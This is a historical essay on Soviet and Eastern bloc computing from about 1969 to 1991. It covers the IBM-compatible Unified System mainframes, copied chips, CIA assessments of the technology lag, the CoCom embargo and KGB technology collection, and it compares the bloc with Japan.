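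The microcode was much harder. When a program adds two numbers, the microcode sends them to the adder, allows time for the total to form and stores it. Each step depends on particular wiring and a particular delay. IBM had written its microcode for hybrid circuits, a stage between separate transistors and integrated circuits. The Soviet machines used integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip and worked at different speeds from IBM's circuits. A step that collected the total at the right moment in an IBM processor could therefore collect it too early or too late in a Soviet one. The CIA called IBM's microcode "practically useless" on the new machines. Soviet engineers had to write new microcode for each model and make its results match IBM's.

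The CIA saw some evidence that the Minsk team had at first used IBM's microcode directly in the ES-1020, which could explain why the earliest machines failed. A software developer had to visit the first customers to correct the programs that controlled the data channels. The ES-1050 avoided the problem because its designers hardwired the control steps, as IBM had done in its fast Model 75.

Each team chose circuits that its own suppliers could make. The ES-1020 and ES-1030 used simple two-sided boards holding up to 24 chips. The East Germans put up to 72 chips on a six-layer board. CIA analysts admired the workmanship but thought the board was denser than the machine needed and must have been expensive to make.

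The ES-1050's problems lay in its chips and circuit boards. Soviet factories probably could not make ordinary chips that ran fast enough, so the designers chose emitter-coupled logic, which is very fast but uses a lot of power. The chips ran extremely hot, and the cabinets could not get rid of the heat. The designers also mounted the chips on 12-layer boards, when American engineers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of such chips. Each added layer is another chance for a fault, so fewer of the boards a factory makes will work. The CIA suspected that Western articles praising multilayer boards had misled the designers, who may not have noticed that American manufacturers had since lost enthusiasm for them. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation. The machine was also much slower than any American computer that used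 emitter-coupled logic.

The main memory was made of ferrite cores, tiny magnetic rings that each held one bit. The designers had specified rings 0.6 millimetres across, but the factories used 0.8-millimetre ones, which needed more power and gave off more heat. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) suggests this is one reason customers usually received a quarter of the planned maximum memory.

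| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (kilobytes) | Usual memory installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The data channels, which move information between the memory and the peripherals while the processor does other work, followed IBM's rules for connecting devices. Goodman thought this let users exchange processors and major units with IBM equipment fairly easily. The CIA was more doubtful because many of the bloc's own peripherals were designed in ways that made them hard to mix with Western ones, though it admitted knowing little about these devices.

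Having manuals did not solve the shortage of materials and parts for peripherals. In the second part of his history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Przhijalkovskiy lists shortages of magnetic varnish and flat metal plates for disks, precision bearings, high-density tape and accurate motors. Most early machines had either 7.25-megabyte Bulgarian disk drives or 30-megabyte Western ones. Bulgaria itself bought large numbers of Western recording heads, which read and write the disk. The CIA reported that dust and temperature changes often stopped the drives.

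### How closely the machines followed IBM's

Western specialists at first disagreed about what to call the result. Davis and Goodman, in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), described the family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman qualified this, calling the Unified System an effective functional duplication. He said that full reverse engineering would mean mass-producing a machine whose parts were interchangeable with the original's, and that nobody had done this with a major computer system. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, also rejects the charge of "direct copying".

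The CIA's 1980 evidence supports them. No model in the family matched any IBM model in both arithmetic and memory. The machines' addition and multiplication times also suggested that they reached the same answers by different steps than IBM's did.

The ES-1040 is the hardest case. In 1977 the CIA believed that the East Germans had taken apart and measured a secretly acquired IBM computer, or its main components, and had tried to copy its physical layout and parts. It estimated that the work took at least 7,000 person-years before the machine was ready for production. But when CIA analysts examined an ES-1040 board for a later study, neither the board nor its connector appeared to be copied from a Western one. The processor could also spread work across several sections of memory, look ahead in the program and queue up to six instructions, a combination that no single IBM model offered. It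 was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM equivalent, the Model 50. The later study is better evidence because its analysts examined the hardware. Both accounts could be right if the East Germans took IBM's machine apart to understand it and then designed their own.

Yet of all the models, the ES-1040 behaved most like IBM's. One ran application programs without problems under an unmodified copy of IBM's DOS operating system. Hungarian specialists tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 and failed. The CIA gives no details of that program, so the failure is weak evidence of how often IBM software failed on the ES-1020, but the contrast suggests that compatibility depended more on how well the engineers understood IBM's design than on how many of its parts they had. In 1977 the CIA had credited the East German success to close cooperation with West German manufacturers. The 1980 study found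 that technical information, both published and secret, had helped the bloc's designers more than the IBM machines they obtained.

### Four years for an operating system

The strongest argument for following IBM had been that it would save years of programming. The bloc adapted both of IBM's operating systems. The smaller one, DOS/ES, ran the low-power models, while OS/ES offered more functions and automation on the medium and large ones (Muench, *Development of OS/ES System*, 1984). DOS/ES could handle three tasks at once, and OS/ES up to 15. DOS/ES also came with translators for Fortran, Cobol and other languages. By the end of 1973 the various versions contained more than four million instructions, and Przhijalkovskiy says no Soviet manufacturer had ever supplied so much software with a computer.

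He had thought in December 1969 that DOS could be working by 1971, but by his own account both systems reached customers in 1973. Dorodnitsyn's warning that the work would take at least four years was about right. In mid-1977 the CIA reported that OS/ES had still not been fully tested and would need several more years of correction.

Western experts cited by the CIA judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, and Goodman agreed. This seems odd, since the bloc's programmers started with a finished product.

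Part of the explanation is that an operating system depends on the hardware more closely than a payroll program does. It has to start a disk drive, respond when a printer runs out of paper and recover when a memory check fails. The new machines differed from IBM's in many small ways, and each difference could cause an error that someone had to trace. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired some System/360s in the 1960s, but the programmers at the Moscow institute seem to have had none at first to check their results against. Levin recalls that they went to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that the institute got its first System/360, second-hand, in 1971. Much of the Soviet work relied on East German material.

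The programmers also lacked experience that they could not get from documents. The CIA singled out integration and testing, the work of getting hundreds of separately written pieces to run together and finding where they fail. Soviet specialists had studied IBM's software within a year or two of its release, and the instrument ministry was adapting it for the ASVT by 1968. But the CIA thought the specialists did not fully understand why IBM had structured its operating systems that way. A programmer who does not know why a routine exists cannot tell whether it is safe to change. The Soviet versions contained no significant improvements on IBM's, and the CIA adds that young programmers found the work tedious.

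The comparison with IBM covers only time, so the bloc may still have used fewer people than a new system would have required. The designers also avoided the risk of spending years on a system that nobody could use. The CIA counted this lower risk as a benefit and said that copying had saved time and labour in some cases. However, the project did not deliver the quick start that its supporters had promised in 1969.

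The larger saving was supposed to come from application programs. Goodman estimated that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on their software. The bloc had little trouble getting this software, since some of its countries had legally bought small and medium System/360s and could take part in SHARE, the main IBM users' group. It had more trouble using it. The CIA found that many IBM programs needed more memory and disk space than the Unified System machines had. Others were designed for American ways of running an organisation, and most needed changes because the Soviet operating system did not match IBM's exactly.

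As a result, Soviet users in 1977 still relied mainly on their own application programs, seven years after the country had chosen IBM for its software. Most of the programs in use had originally run on the Minsk-32, and programmers had rewritten them for the new machines. Minsk later added a feature to its DOS that let the new machines run Minsk-32 programs directly.

### Output and the missed plans

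According to Goodman, the Minsk plant built a small first batch of ES-1020s and took them back within two months for redesign. Soviet planners had wanted 20 ES-1020s in 1971, but Bodrova and colleagues found that the plant built five, and that the ES-1030 was not even ready for state acceptance tests that year. In 1973, the CIA estimated in *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* that the whole programme was at least three years behind schedule.

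Output then rose quickly, as the CIA's estimates show.

| Unified System computers built | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 10 | 35 | 175 | 450 | 700 | 1,370 |
| All countries | 10 | 40 | 206 | 559 | 886 | 1,701 |

The CIA considered this only 10 to 15 per cent of what the planners had expected. Goodman thought production might have been a third of the plan. Neither had seen a plan, and the CIA's figure depends on a hint by Rakovsky in 1971 that users would receive 12,000 to 15,000 machines in five years. Rakovsky may have been boasting, but his number was in line with official ambitions, since the 1967 decree had called for 24,300 computers of all kinds by 1975.

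The problem did not show in the official statistics for 1971. The country exceeded its plan for computer equipment by 14 per cent in rouble value, and the Ministry of the Radio Industry exceeded its own by 20 per cent. Bodrova and colleagues found that the surplus came mostly from parts that factories within a ministry supplied to one another and from additional small computers for engineering calculations.

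The failure had several causes, according to archival documents. The shrinking budget slowed construction, and in 1968 builders completed 90,000 square metres of floor space instead of 126,000. By March 1971 only three of the 12 computer factories planned for the previous five years were close to completion, and six others had no funds. The electronics ministry delivered chips six to eight months late. Many customers had not prepared rooms for their computers, and the planning rules gave them little reason to hurry. An organisation that failed to install a computer one year had no target for installing it the next, so nobody held it responsible for finishing.

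Organisations under the instrument ministry received six ES-1020s in 1972 but could not use any of them, because the Radio Industry ministry had delivered them without software. The Academy's space research institute also had one standing idle. The ES-1020 cost 50% more than the faster Minsk-32.

The CIA found further causes inside the factories. Military buyers took the best chips first. Workers wired the machines and inserted components by hand. They tested with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, whereas Western manufacturers used computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) adds that design institutes and factories coordinated so poorly that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the plant that would make it.

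Military inspection made the machines heavier and more expensive. The Defence Ministry required all equipment to withstand shocks of 15 times the force of gravity. Przhijalkovskiy says the military bought no more than a fifth of the output, so civilian customers paid for protection they did not need. Levin defends the military standards as a way of raising quality, but admits that the computers' reliability "leaved much to be desired".

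Coordination among the allies was also poor. In November 1971 the director of the project's coordination centre, A. S. Frolov, complained to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that partner countries were using Western chips and licences without agreement. According to papers attached to his letter, the partners were also developing competing small computers, tape units and disk drives. Soviet chips cost far more than chips on the world market, and IBM was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s with a guarantee at a quarter of their original price.

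### Better than what came before

The CIA compared the Unified System with the plan for it and with IBM's machines. Goodman, writing in 1979, also compared it with earlier Soviet computers, and by that standard it was a considerable success. The bloc had learned to produce reasonably modern computers in quantity. Soviet output of computer hardware was now second only to that of the United States, counting American companies' foreign plants. For the first time, ordinary users could generally get disk storage and printers that handled the Cyrillic alphabet. The card readers were slow but did not destroy the cards. The peripherals were good enough for users to attach them to older Soviet machines as well.

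A common standard also made it worth teaching people to use the machines. Books on the Unified System were printed in editions of 50,000 to 100,000, whereas 10,000 copies had once been a large printing for a Soviet programming textbook.

The hardware improved as the engineers gained experience. The ES-1022 of 1975 did 80,000 operations a second, four times as many as the ES-1020, and the ES-1033 of 1976 did 200,000. The CIA thought that the Kazan plant had designed the ES-1033 from scratch instead of modifying the ES-1030, and that it used one arrangement of internal connections only a couple of years after Western makers of IBM-compatible machines did. Poland's ES-1032 had the same architecture as these computers but used American chips. Its processor, memory and channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet models needed three. Przhijalkovskiy concluded that components mattered more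 than architecture, and complained that Soviet officials kept arguing about architecture.

By 1979, he writes, Unified System machines made up about 72 per cent of Soviet computers. That share must be of general-purpose machines only, because the CIA calculated that they accounted for only 17 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Military, scientific and industrial-control computers made up much of the rest.

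It is hard to say how much of the progress came from following IBM. The standard disks and tapes, the operating systems and the program library plainly came from doing so. But the government also gave the Unified System more factories, people and political attention than it had ever given the Ural-10, and Goodman himself cites the difference as proof of what Soviet industry could do when leaders made something a priority. A Soviet-designed computer family with the same support might also have had usable printers. It would still have lacked IBM's software, though Soviet users were getting less from that software than the planners had hoped.

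The partners were satisfied enough with the first series to develop a second, modelled on the System/370, in the second half of the 1970s. Its main new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory. The CIA noted that Soviet or East German engineers could have added their own form of virtual memory to the earlier machines. Those machines could not have run IBM's new operating systems, so the engineers waited and followed IBM's design. They also tried and failed to buy a general licence for IBM's virtual-memory software.

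### Machines without service

By 1979 the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could maintain. Goodman thought that hardware and basic software no longer held Soviet computing back as they once had, and that the difficulty was now getting organisations to use the machines properly. The new computers were also harder to maintain. An engineer with a soldering iron could often keep a Minsk-22 running, but a Unified System installation had far more complicated electronics, an operating system that few people understood, and peripherals from several countries.

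The government set up a central service organisation with regional branches, which trained staff and handled repairs under warranty. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this was one reason for the ES family's popularity. Goodman, relying largely on complaints in the Soviet press, found that the service did not yet work well even in the big cities. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan had kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and dust got into the disk drives. The institute's machines worked three hours a day against a norm of 15.

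That was an extreme case. The CIA reported that Soviet computers ran for an average of 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western organisations thought a computer had to run for 16 to 18 to justify its cost. Running one took two and a half to three times as many people as in the West. Some dissatisfied owners sent their ES-1020s back to the factory to be converted into ES-1022s.

Planners still rewarded factories for output rather than service, so a manager who sent good engineers to repair old machines risked missing the targets. American customers could refuse to pay, sue or switch suppliers, but Soviet customers had to use the supplier the planners had chosen and could do little more than complain to a newspaper. Military and party users got better treatment because they had the power to demand it. Software support was also poor, because Soviet program libraries were badly organised and there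 were no independent firms to adapt programs to customers' needs.

Goodman attributed IBM's hold on the market mainly to the help it gave its customers, and thought Soviet leaders could not allow a similar service industry without loosening central control of the economy. Many Soviet managers also had reason to avoid computers. They often met their targets through unofficial deals with other enterprises, and accurate computer records would have made those deals easier for auditors to find.

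## 1970–1991: copied chips, the Western embargo and the growing lag

The designers of the Unified System could use any circuits, as long as their machines carried out IBM's instructions. The factories that supplied their chips copied American products much more closely, which proved harder.

### From photographs to a working chip

A chip is a piece of silicon with transistors and wiring built on it in layers. To copy one, engineers open the casing and photograph the surface under a microscope. They then strip away and photograph one layer at a time until they can trace every transistor and connection. From these photographs they redraw the layout and use it to make masks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer's pattern onto fresh silicon.

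This takes patience and good equipment, but the original chip contains the information the engineers need. It contains much less information about how the factory made it. The engineers may not know how long the silicon stayed in the furnace, how hot the furnace was or how clean the chemicals were. They have to find out by experiment, with the materials and machines they can get. They measure success by the yield, the share of finished chips that work. A factory with a low yield can produce samples but cannot supply a computer industry at a reasonable price.

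A slow copy of the System/360 could still calculate a payroll correctly, but a copied chip also has to match the original's speed and electrical behaviour, or circuits that use it may fail.

The ES-1020 and ES-1030 used the Soviet 155 series of chips, which followed the 7400 series from the American company Texas Instruments, a set of simple logic chips that designers combined into larger circuits. The two series were pin-for-pin compatible, so each metal leg on a Soviet chip did the same job as the matching leg on the American one. A 1980 CIA study found that the circuit diagrams in early descriptions of the two computers were identical to the American diagrams. Later Soviet chips had an extra transistor.

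The extra transistor dealt with saturation. A transistor in the chip's output works as a switch. If the circuit drives it too hard, it fills with electric charge and cannot turn off until the charge drains away, which slows the chip. By 1980 American manufacturers prevented this by adding gold to some parts of the silicon but not others. This required accurate masks and close control of diffusion, the process that spreads small amounts of another substance into the silicon. Soviet factories had production problems with the original design, and the engineers changed the circuit.

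Texas Instruments also used an extra transistor, but in a high-speed version that ran almost twice as fast as its basic chip. The Soviet chip needed one just to match the basic version's speed. The CIA concluded that Soviet masking and diffusion were five to seven years behind the American industry. However, its analysts thought the Soviet engineers might have copied the extra transistor from another American range, possibly Sylvania's. If so, the diagram is weaker evidence about Soviet factories.

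A memory factory in Yerevan provides clearer evidence about materials. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete plant from a Japanese company, with enough documentation to build more like it. The plant made plated-wire memory, which stores information in a magnetic film on fine wires. According to the CIA's 1985 study, the company handed over the factory in December 1976, with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA's information was that the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

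### Microprocessors and minicomputers

By late 1984 the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, a computer's processor on one chip or a few, and thought that most of them followed American models. The K580 was based on Intel's 8080A and appeared in 1978, about four years after Intel introduced the 8080. Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own manufacturing processes, so the K580 was not an exact copy. They could also design a microprocessor themselves, judging by an American firm's examination of another chip, the K587.

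The CIA estimated that a team that had a Western microprocessor would need one to four years to reverse engineer it. By comparison, a novice with a single copy of a program could start duplicating it immediately.

Many Soviet microprocessors divided the work among several small chips, each handling two, four or eight bits of a number. This was easier for Soviet factories than putting everything on one chip, which requires better equipment and tighter control. But it made the product bigger, more expensive and less reliable. Soviet engineers used this design even with types of transistor for which Western and Japanese companies considered it inefficient.

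Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would mean between 60,000 and 600,000. Low output also slowed improvement. American manufacturers said they learned from making chips in high volume, because a factory that makes millions of them soon discovers which production step is causing defects.

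The Soviet Union did better with minicomputers, the smaller machines that laboratories and factories used. In 1974 it and its allies set up a council to coordinate a common family, called SM. The first two models, the SM-1 and SM-2, followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software, so copying it brought little benefit. The SM-3 and SM-4 followed the PDP-11 from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and ran DEC's programs without changes. The CIA put the lag in minicomputers at four to six years, several years less than for mainframes.

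Again, the dates understate the gap, because the Soviet Union made far fewer machines. Soviet officials complained of yield and reliability problems in 1979 and hoped to be making 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982. DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981. By then Soviet engineers were working on a machine that could run software for DEC's next family, the VAX. The CIA expected them to copy the VAX-11/750 rather than the original VAX-11/780 of 1978, because the 750's processor fitted on four circuit boards instead of 23.

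Two ministries also hindered each other. The instrument ministry made most of the minicomputers but depended on the electronics ministry for chips. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry decided to build its own copies of DEC's machines, which would have made it the instrument ministry's competitor as well as its supplier.

### The embargo

The Soviet Union could not simply buy what its factories failed to make, because the United States and its allies restricted sales through CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno describe CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now* as a "gentlemen's agreement" without the status of a treaty. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their representatives met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods with military uses that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and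 power-generating equipment.

A government that wanted to sell something on the lists could ask for an exception if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or would probably stay in civilian use. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom handled thousands of exceptions a year, including some requested by the United States. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

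American officials gradually realised that their export controls had focused too much on finished products. In 1976 a Defense Department task force, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, recommended concentrating on the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. This made sense for chips, because a production line would keep supplying a buyer after a shipment of chips had run out. It also made the controls harder to limit, because civilian and military factories used the same knowledge. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

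CoCom's members did not enforce the lists equally. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled its goods after the first foreign buyer resold them. A smuggler could therefore ship an American machine to a company in a friendly country, lie about who would use it and send it on to the Soviet bloc.

### Buying, smuggling and spying

The Soviet Union could legally obtain much of what it wanted. Its specialists read technical journals, attended conferences and took part in scientific exchanges. It also bought some IBM computers openly and acquired large Western computer systems for the travel agency Intourist and the airline Aeroflot.

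The Soviet Union used its intelligence services to get the rest. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western technology. By the early 1980s, Lind and Mastanduno report, about 1,000 KGB officers worldwide were collecting it. About 60 were at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley, looking for chips and chip designs, and 100 worked from the embassy in Tokyo. The KGB placed agents in companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy firms to place orders.

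These methods brought in large machines as well as documents. Jan Herring, a CIA official, said the Soviets had illegally acquired chip-making and design equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which "doesn't go out of this country in a diplomatic pouch". Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Galeev and Sastry list the Bruchhausen case, in which smugglers supplied semiconductor technology between 1977 and 1980, and the diversion of a VAX computer in 1983. They say that both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, and that the American reaction was weak.

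Only one case provoked a severe reaction, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

Imported equipment did not always go where it was most useful. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee had tried to get the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines and bid against one another. Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing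 paper.

### What the embargo achieved

Nobody has measured the effect of CoCom very well. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls and was therefore judging his own programme, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. That figure covers the whole lead, and the controls were only one reason for it, so it does not show how much delay the embargo caused.

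The Defense Department later arrived at very different figures, using papers that a source inside Directorate T had passed to the West. It calculated that Soviet collection had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead was 10 years or more in the mid-1970s, Mountain's estimate for 1978 was far too low. The two calculations may have measured different things, such as the best Soviet sample and the chips factories could produce in quantity. The department was also pressing for tighter controls in the 1980s, and evidence that theft was shrinking the lead helped its case.

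The economist Philip Hanson was more cautious, concluding in his 1981 study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Merton adds that a 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. The report gave more weight to bad production and management.

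Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they also call its results mixed. They don't estimate how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without it. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence of its effect is how hard Soviet officials lobbied against the controls. Their lobbying suggests the controls hurt the Soviet Union, but doesn't show how many years they added to the lag. A National Academies panel pointed out that denying technology also forced the Soviet Union to spend more on its own military research, including on dead ends that it could have avoided by using Western results.

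The embargo probably did the most harm by restricting production equipment. Soviet engineers could draw the layout of a stolen chip, but they needed Western machines to make good copies in large numbers, and they had to spend heavily to smuggle those machines in. But the Yerevan plant shows that even a complete factory was not always enough.

### Each new IBM generation

The Unified System created a different kind of dependence, because its future designs had to follow IBM's. The second series copied features of IBM's System/370. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced the ES-1036, which an export brochure described as the first stage of a third series. The CIA suspected that the new machines would copy IBM's 303X and 43XX families, introduced in the late 1970s.

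Reliance on IBM's software made it hard to change course. The CIA believed that by the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978, sometimes under different names. The Soviet operating systems kept IBM's commands and messages in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Programmers elsewhere in the bloc were already adapting the next versions, and those in Czechoslovakia tested theirs on a real IBM 370.

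The planners could have stopped following IBM at any point, but they would have lost access to its later programs. They had also spent heavily on factories, training and software for the second series, and the CIA estimated that such an investment would take about seven years to recover.

Meanwhile IBM's designs were becoming harder to copy without spying. IBM had published much of the information about its early operating systems, but in the 1970s it began moving parts of the operating system into microcode, which it did not publish.

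If an operating system used a hundred ordinary instructions to switch between programs, IBM could replace them with one new instruction and put the detailed steps in the microcode. The next version of the operating system would then stop on any computer that did not recognise that instruction. Soviet engineers could add the instruction to their own machines if they knew exactly what it did in every case, including when errors occurred, but they could no longer learn this by reading the program.

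The CIA therefore expected the bloc to aim its covert collection at IBM itself. Even with stolen microcode, the engineers would have had to write their own version for Soviet circuits, as they had for the first series. In 1969 the supporters of IBM's architecture had counted on published manuals and freely available programs, but by 1980 the choice of that architecture was making the country more dependent on espionage.

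### How fast the lag grew

In its 1980 study, the CIA estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

If these dates mean 1975, 1988 and 1972, a new Soviet computer in 1975 would have matched a Western model from 1968, and in 1988 Soviet users would have the equivalent of a 1972 model. The lag would therefore grow from seven years to 16 in 13 years, or by about 0.7 years per year. With other reasonable readings of "late 1980s" and "early 1970s", it grows by between 0.6 and 0.8 years per year.

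The later estimates do not show anything like this for new machines.

| Date | Lag implied by the 1980 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 | about 13 years | CIA: 7–8 years for mainframes by first installation, or 11–12 counting quantity, quality and value for money |
| Late 1986 | about 15 years | Conference of experts: 5–10 years or more for information technology in general |

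The CIA's 1985 study found that machines in both the first and second series had reached users seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, so by that measure the lag had hardly grown. The second estimate comes from the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which reports the views of academics, executives and officials at a conference in November 1986. They thought Soviet computers were at least one generation behind and expected the overall lag to still be five to ten years in 1995.

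The 1980 forecast may have been better than this comparison suggests. The CIA started from the age of new products but predicted what people would be using, and users keep computers for years. Anyone still running a second-series machine in 1988 had something close to an early System/370, as the CIA had predicted. The later estimates mostly compare first deliveries, so they don't measure how common this was. The forecast was still too pessimistic about what Soviet industry could build.

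Much of the lag developed before the Soviet Union started making IBM-compatible computers. In 1951, Lebedev's MESM was one or two years behind the first American and British machines of its type. The ES-1020 reached customers in 1972, about seven years after the first System/360 deliveries, and Soviet officials had spent almost five of those years reaching a decision. The second series was just as late, but slow decision-making does not explain that delay.

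Even a lag that stayed constant in years could mean a large gap in transistor counts. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* cites Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a new chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a country four years behind makes chips with a quarter as many transistors as the leader's, and one eight years behind makes chips with a sixteenth as many. A lagging country has to improve as fast as the leader just to keep the ratio from getting worse. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that even if the country expanded its electronics industry fivefold by 1995, it would only maintain the existing lag.

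### Copying, factories, planning or the embargo

In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller blames the Soviet lag on the decision to copy. As Lind and Mastanduno summarise his argument, copying condemned the Soviets to "backwardness" because by the time their engineers had obtained a Western product, worked out how to make it and equipped a factory, Western companies had moved on to something better.

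Copying must explain part of the lag, since nobody can copy a chip before it exists. If reverse engineering took one to four years, it could account for much of the four-to-six-year lag in microprocessors. The 1986 conference also concluded that even a successful policy of following the West would probably leave the Soviet Union at least a generation behind. Some Soviet officials had begun to criticise the reliance on copying for similar reasons.

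But copying does not explain why some copied products were so much later than others. The CIA's 1985 study allows a comparison.

| Technology | Soviet lag in late 1984, in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| High-performance disks | about 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

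Disk and tape drives, which depend on fine mechanics and good materials, had the longest lags. Soviet and Bulgarian engineers adopted some features of Western disk drives, such as a new type of motor for moving the heads, very soon after they appeared, so ideas were not the main obstacle, but the engineers could not build drives that performed as well. Weak manufacturing also affected computers that were not copies of IBM's. At the end of 1984 the Soviet Union still had no supercomputer comparable to the American Cray-1 of 1976, and the CIA believed that poor disks were slowing or ruling out many uses of the Elbrus-1, a large scientific computer from Lebedev's old institute.

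Miller, too, sees causes besides copying. He told Freethink that American chipmakers had a huge civilian market, which paid for research and mass production. They could also use cheap labour in Southeast Asia and expertise in Europe and Japan. Soviet chip factories sold mainly to the military and had nothing similar.

Central planning helps explain why the factories stayed weak. Managers had to meet output quotas, and installing a new process meant stopping production and perhaps missing the target. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about one another's work, so they repeated it. When a chip design changed, the planned economy was slow to supply the new materials and parts. The CIA also blamed a lack of computers, which Western engineers increasingly used to design chips and run factories.

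The planning system could produce good results when leaders concentrated resources on one goal. Soviet missiles each carried three computers in case one failed. Individual computers broke down in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of them. The experts at the 1986 conference found that the country did relatively well in fields suited to a big national programme, such as telecommunications. It did worse with computers, where progress depended on many industries improving together. No ministry controlled the quality of the metal, chemicals, chips and motors that a good disk drive needed.

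The evidence suggests that weak manufacturing was the main cause of the lag and that central planning was the main reason it was so hard to fix. Copying made it nearly impossible to be less than one generation behind, and the embargo made good production equipment scarcer and more expensive. The embargo's importance is harder to judge, partly because the Soviet Union used some of the equipment it bought legally so poorly. Designing their own mainframe would have spared Soviet engineers the wait for IBM's next model, but the machine would have needed the same chips, disks and tape drives.

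## 1964–1991: Japan, Poland and East Germany as comparisons

If copying alone had ruined Soviet computing, Japan, Poland and East Germany should have fared about as badly, because they copied too. Japan copied IBM in a market economy with good factories. Poland had central planning and weak factories, but copied a British computer with its maker's help. East Germany had the same kind of economy as Poland and relied heavily on spies.

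### Japan: faster machines and expensive lawsuits

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, let IBM manufacture in the country only after IBM agreed in 1960 to license its patents to Japanese firms. The next year the government backed a leasing company that bought Japanese computers and rented them out, so the manufacturers did not have to wait years for their money. Import controls protected Japanese manufacturers until the mid-1970s.

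Hitachi also had a licence from RCA (Sikora, *Polska Droga do RIAD*, 2019). RCA's machines used most of the System/360's ordinary instructions, so Hitachi's engineers learned much of IBM's architecture legally and with an American manufacturer's help. Fujitsu, the other main company here, had designed its computers without a foreign partner.

In 1971 MITI pushed Japan's six big computer makers into three pairs and subsidised them to compete with IBM's new System/370. Fujitsu and Hitachi agreed to make IBM-compatible machines, but each built its own and they remained rivals.

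Fujitsu learned most from Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's designers. He had left IBM in 1970 to build compatible computers and was running out of money when Fujitsu invested in his company in 1972. Fujitsu sent engineers to work on the design and then manufactured much of the hardware. Amdahl knew why IBM had designed the architecture as it had, which Soviet engineers had to guess from manuals.

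The first Amdahl computer, the 470V/6 of 1975, was faster than IBM's top model and cost less. It used emitter-coupled logic, the fast, hot type of circuit that had caused so much trouble in the Soviet ES-1050. Amdahl and Fujitsu put up to about 100 logic circuits on each chip and gave every chip its own cooling fins so that air could carry off the heat. Fujitsu sold a closely related machine in Japan.

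American buyers could run IBM's operating system on an Amdahl computer, so Amdahl did not have to write one. In Japan, Fujitsu and Hitachi supplied operating systems modelled on IBM's, which later led to legal trouble.

Both companies also made chips for many other products. From 1976 to 1980 they and three competitors took part in a joint research programme on advanced chip manufacturing, and the government paid roughly 40 per cent of the cost. Japanese factories sold memory chips all over the world, and high output gave them the practice that Soviet factories lacked. By the mid-1980s Japan made more semiconductors than the United States.

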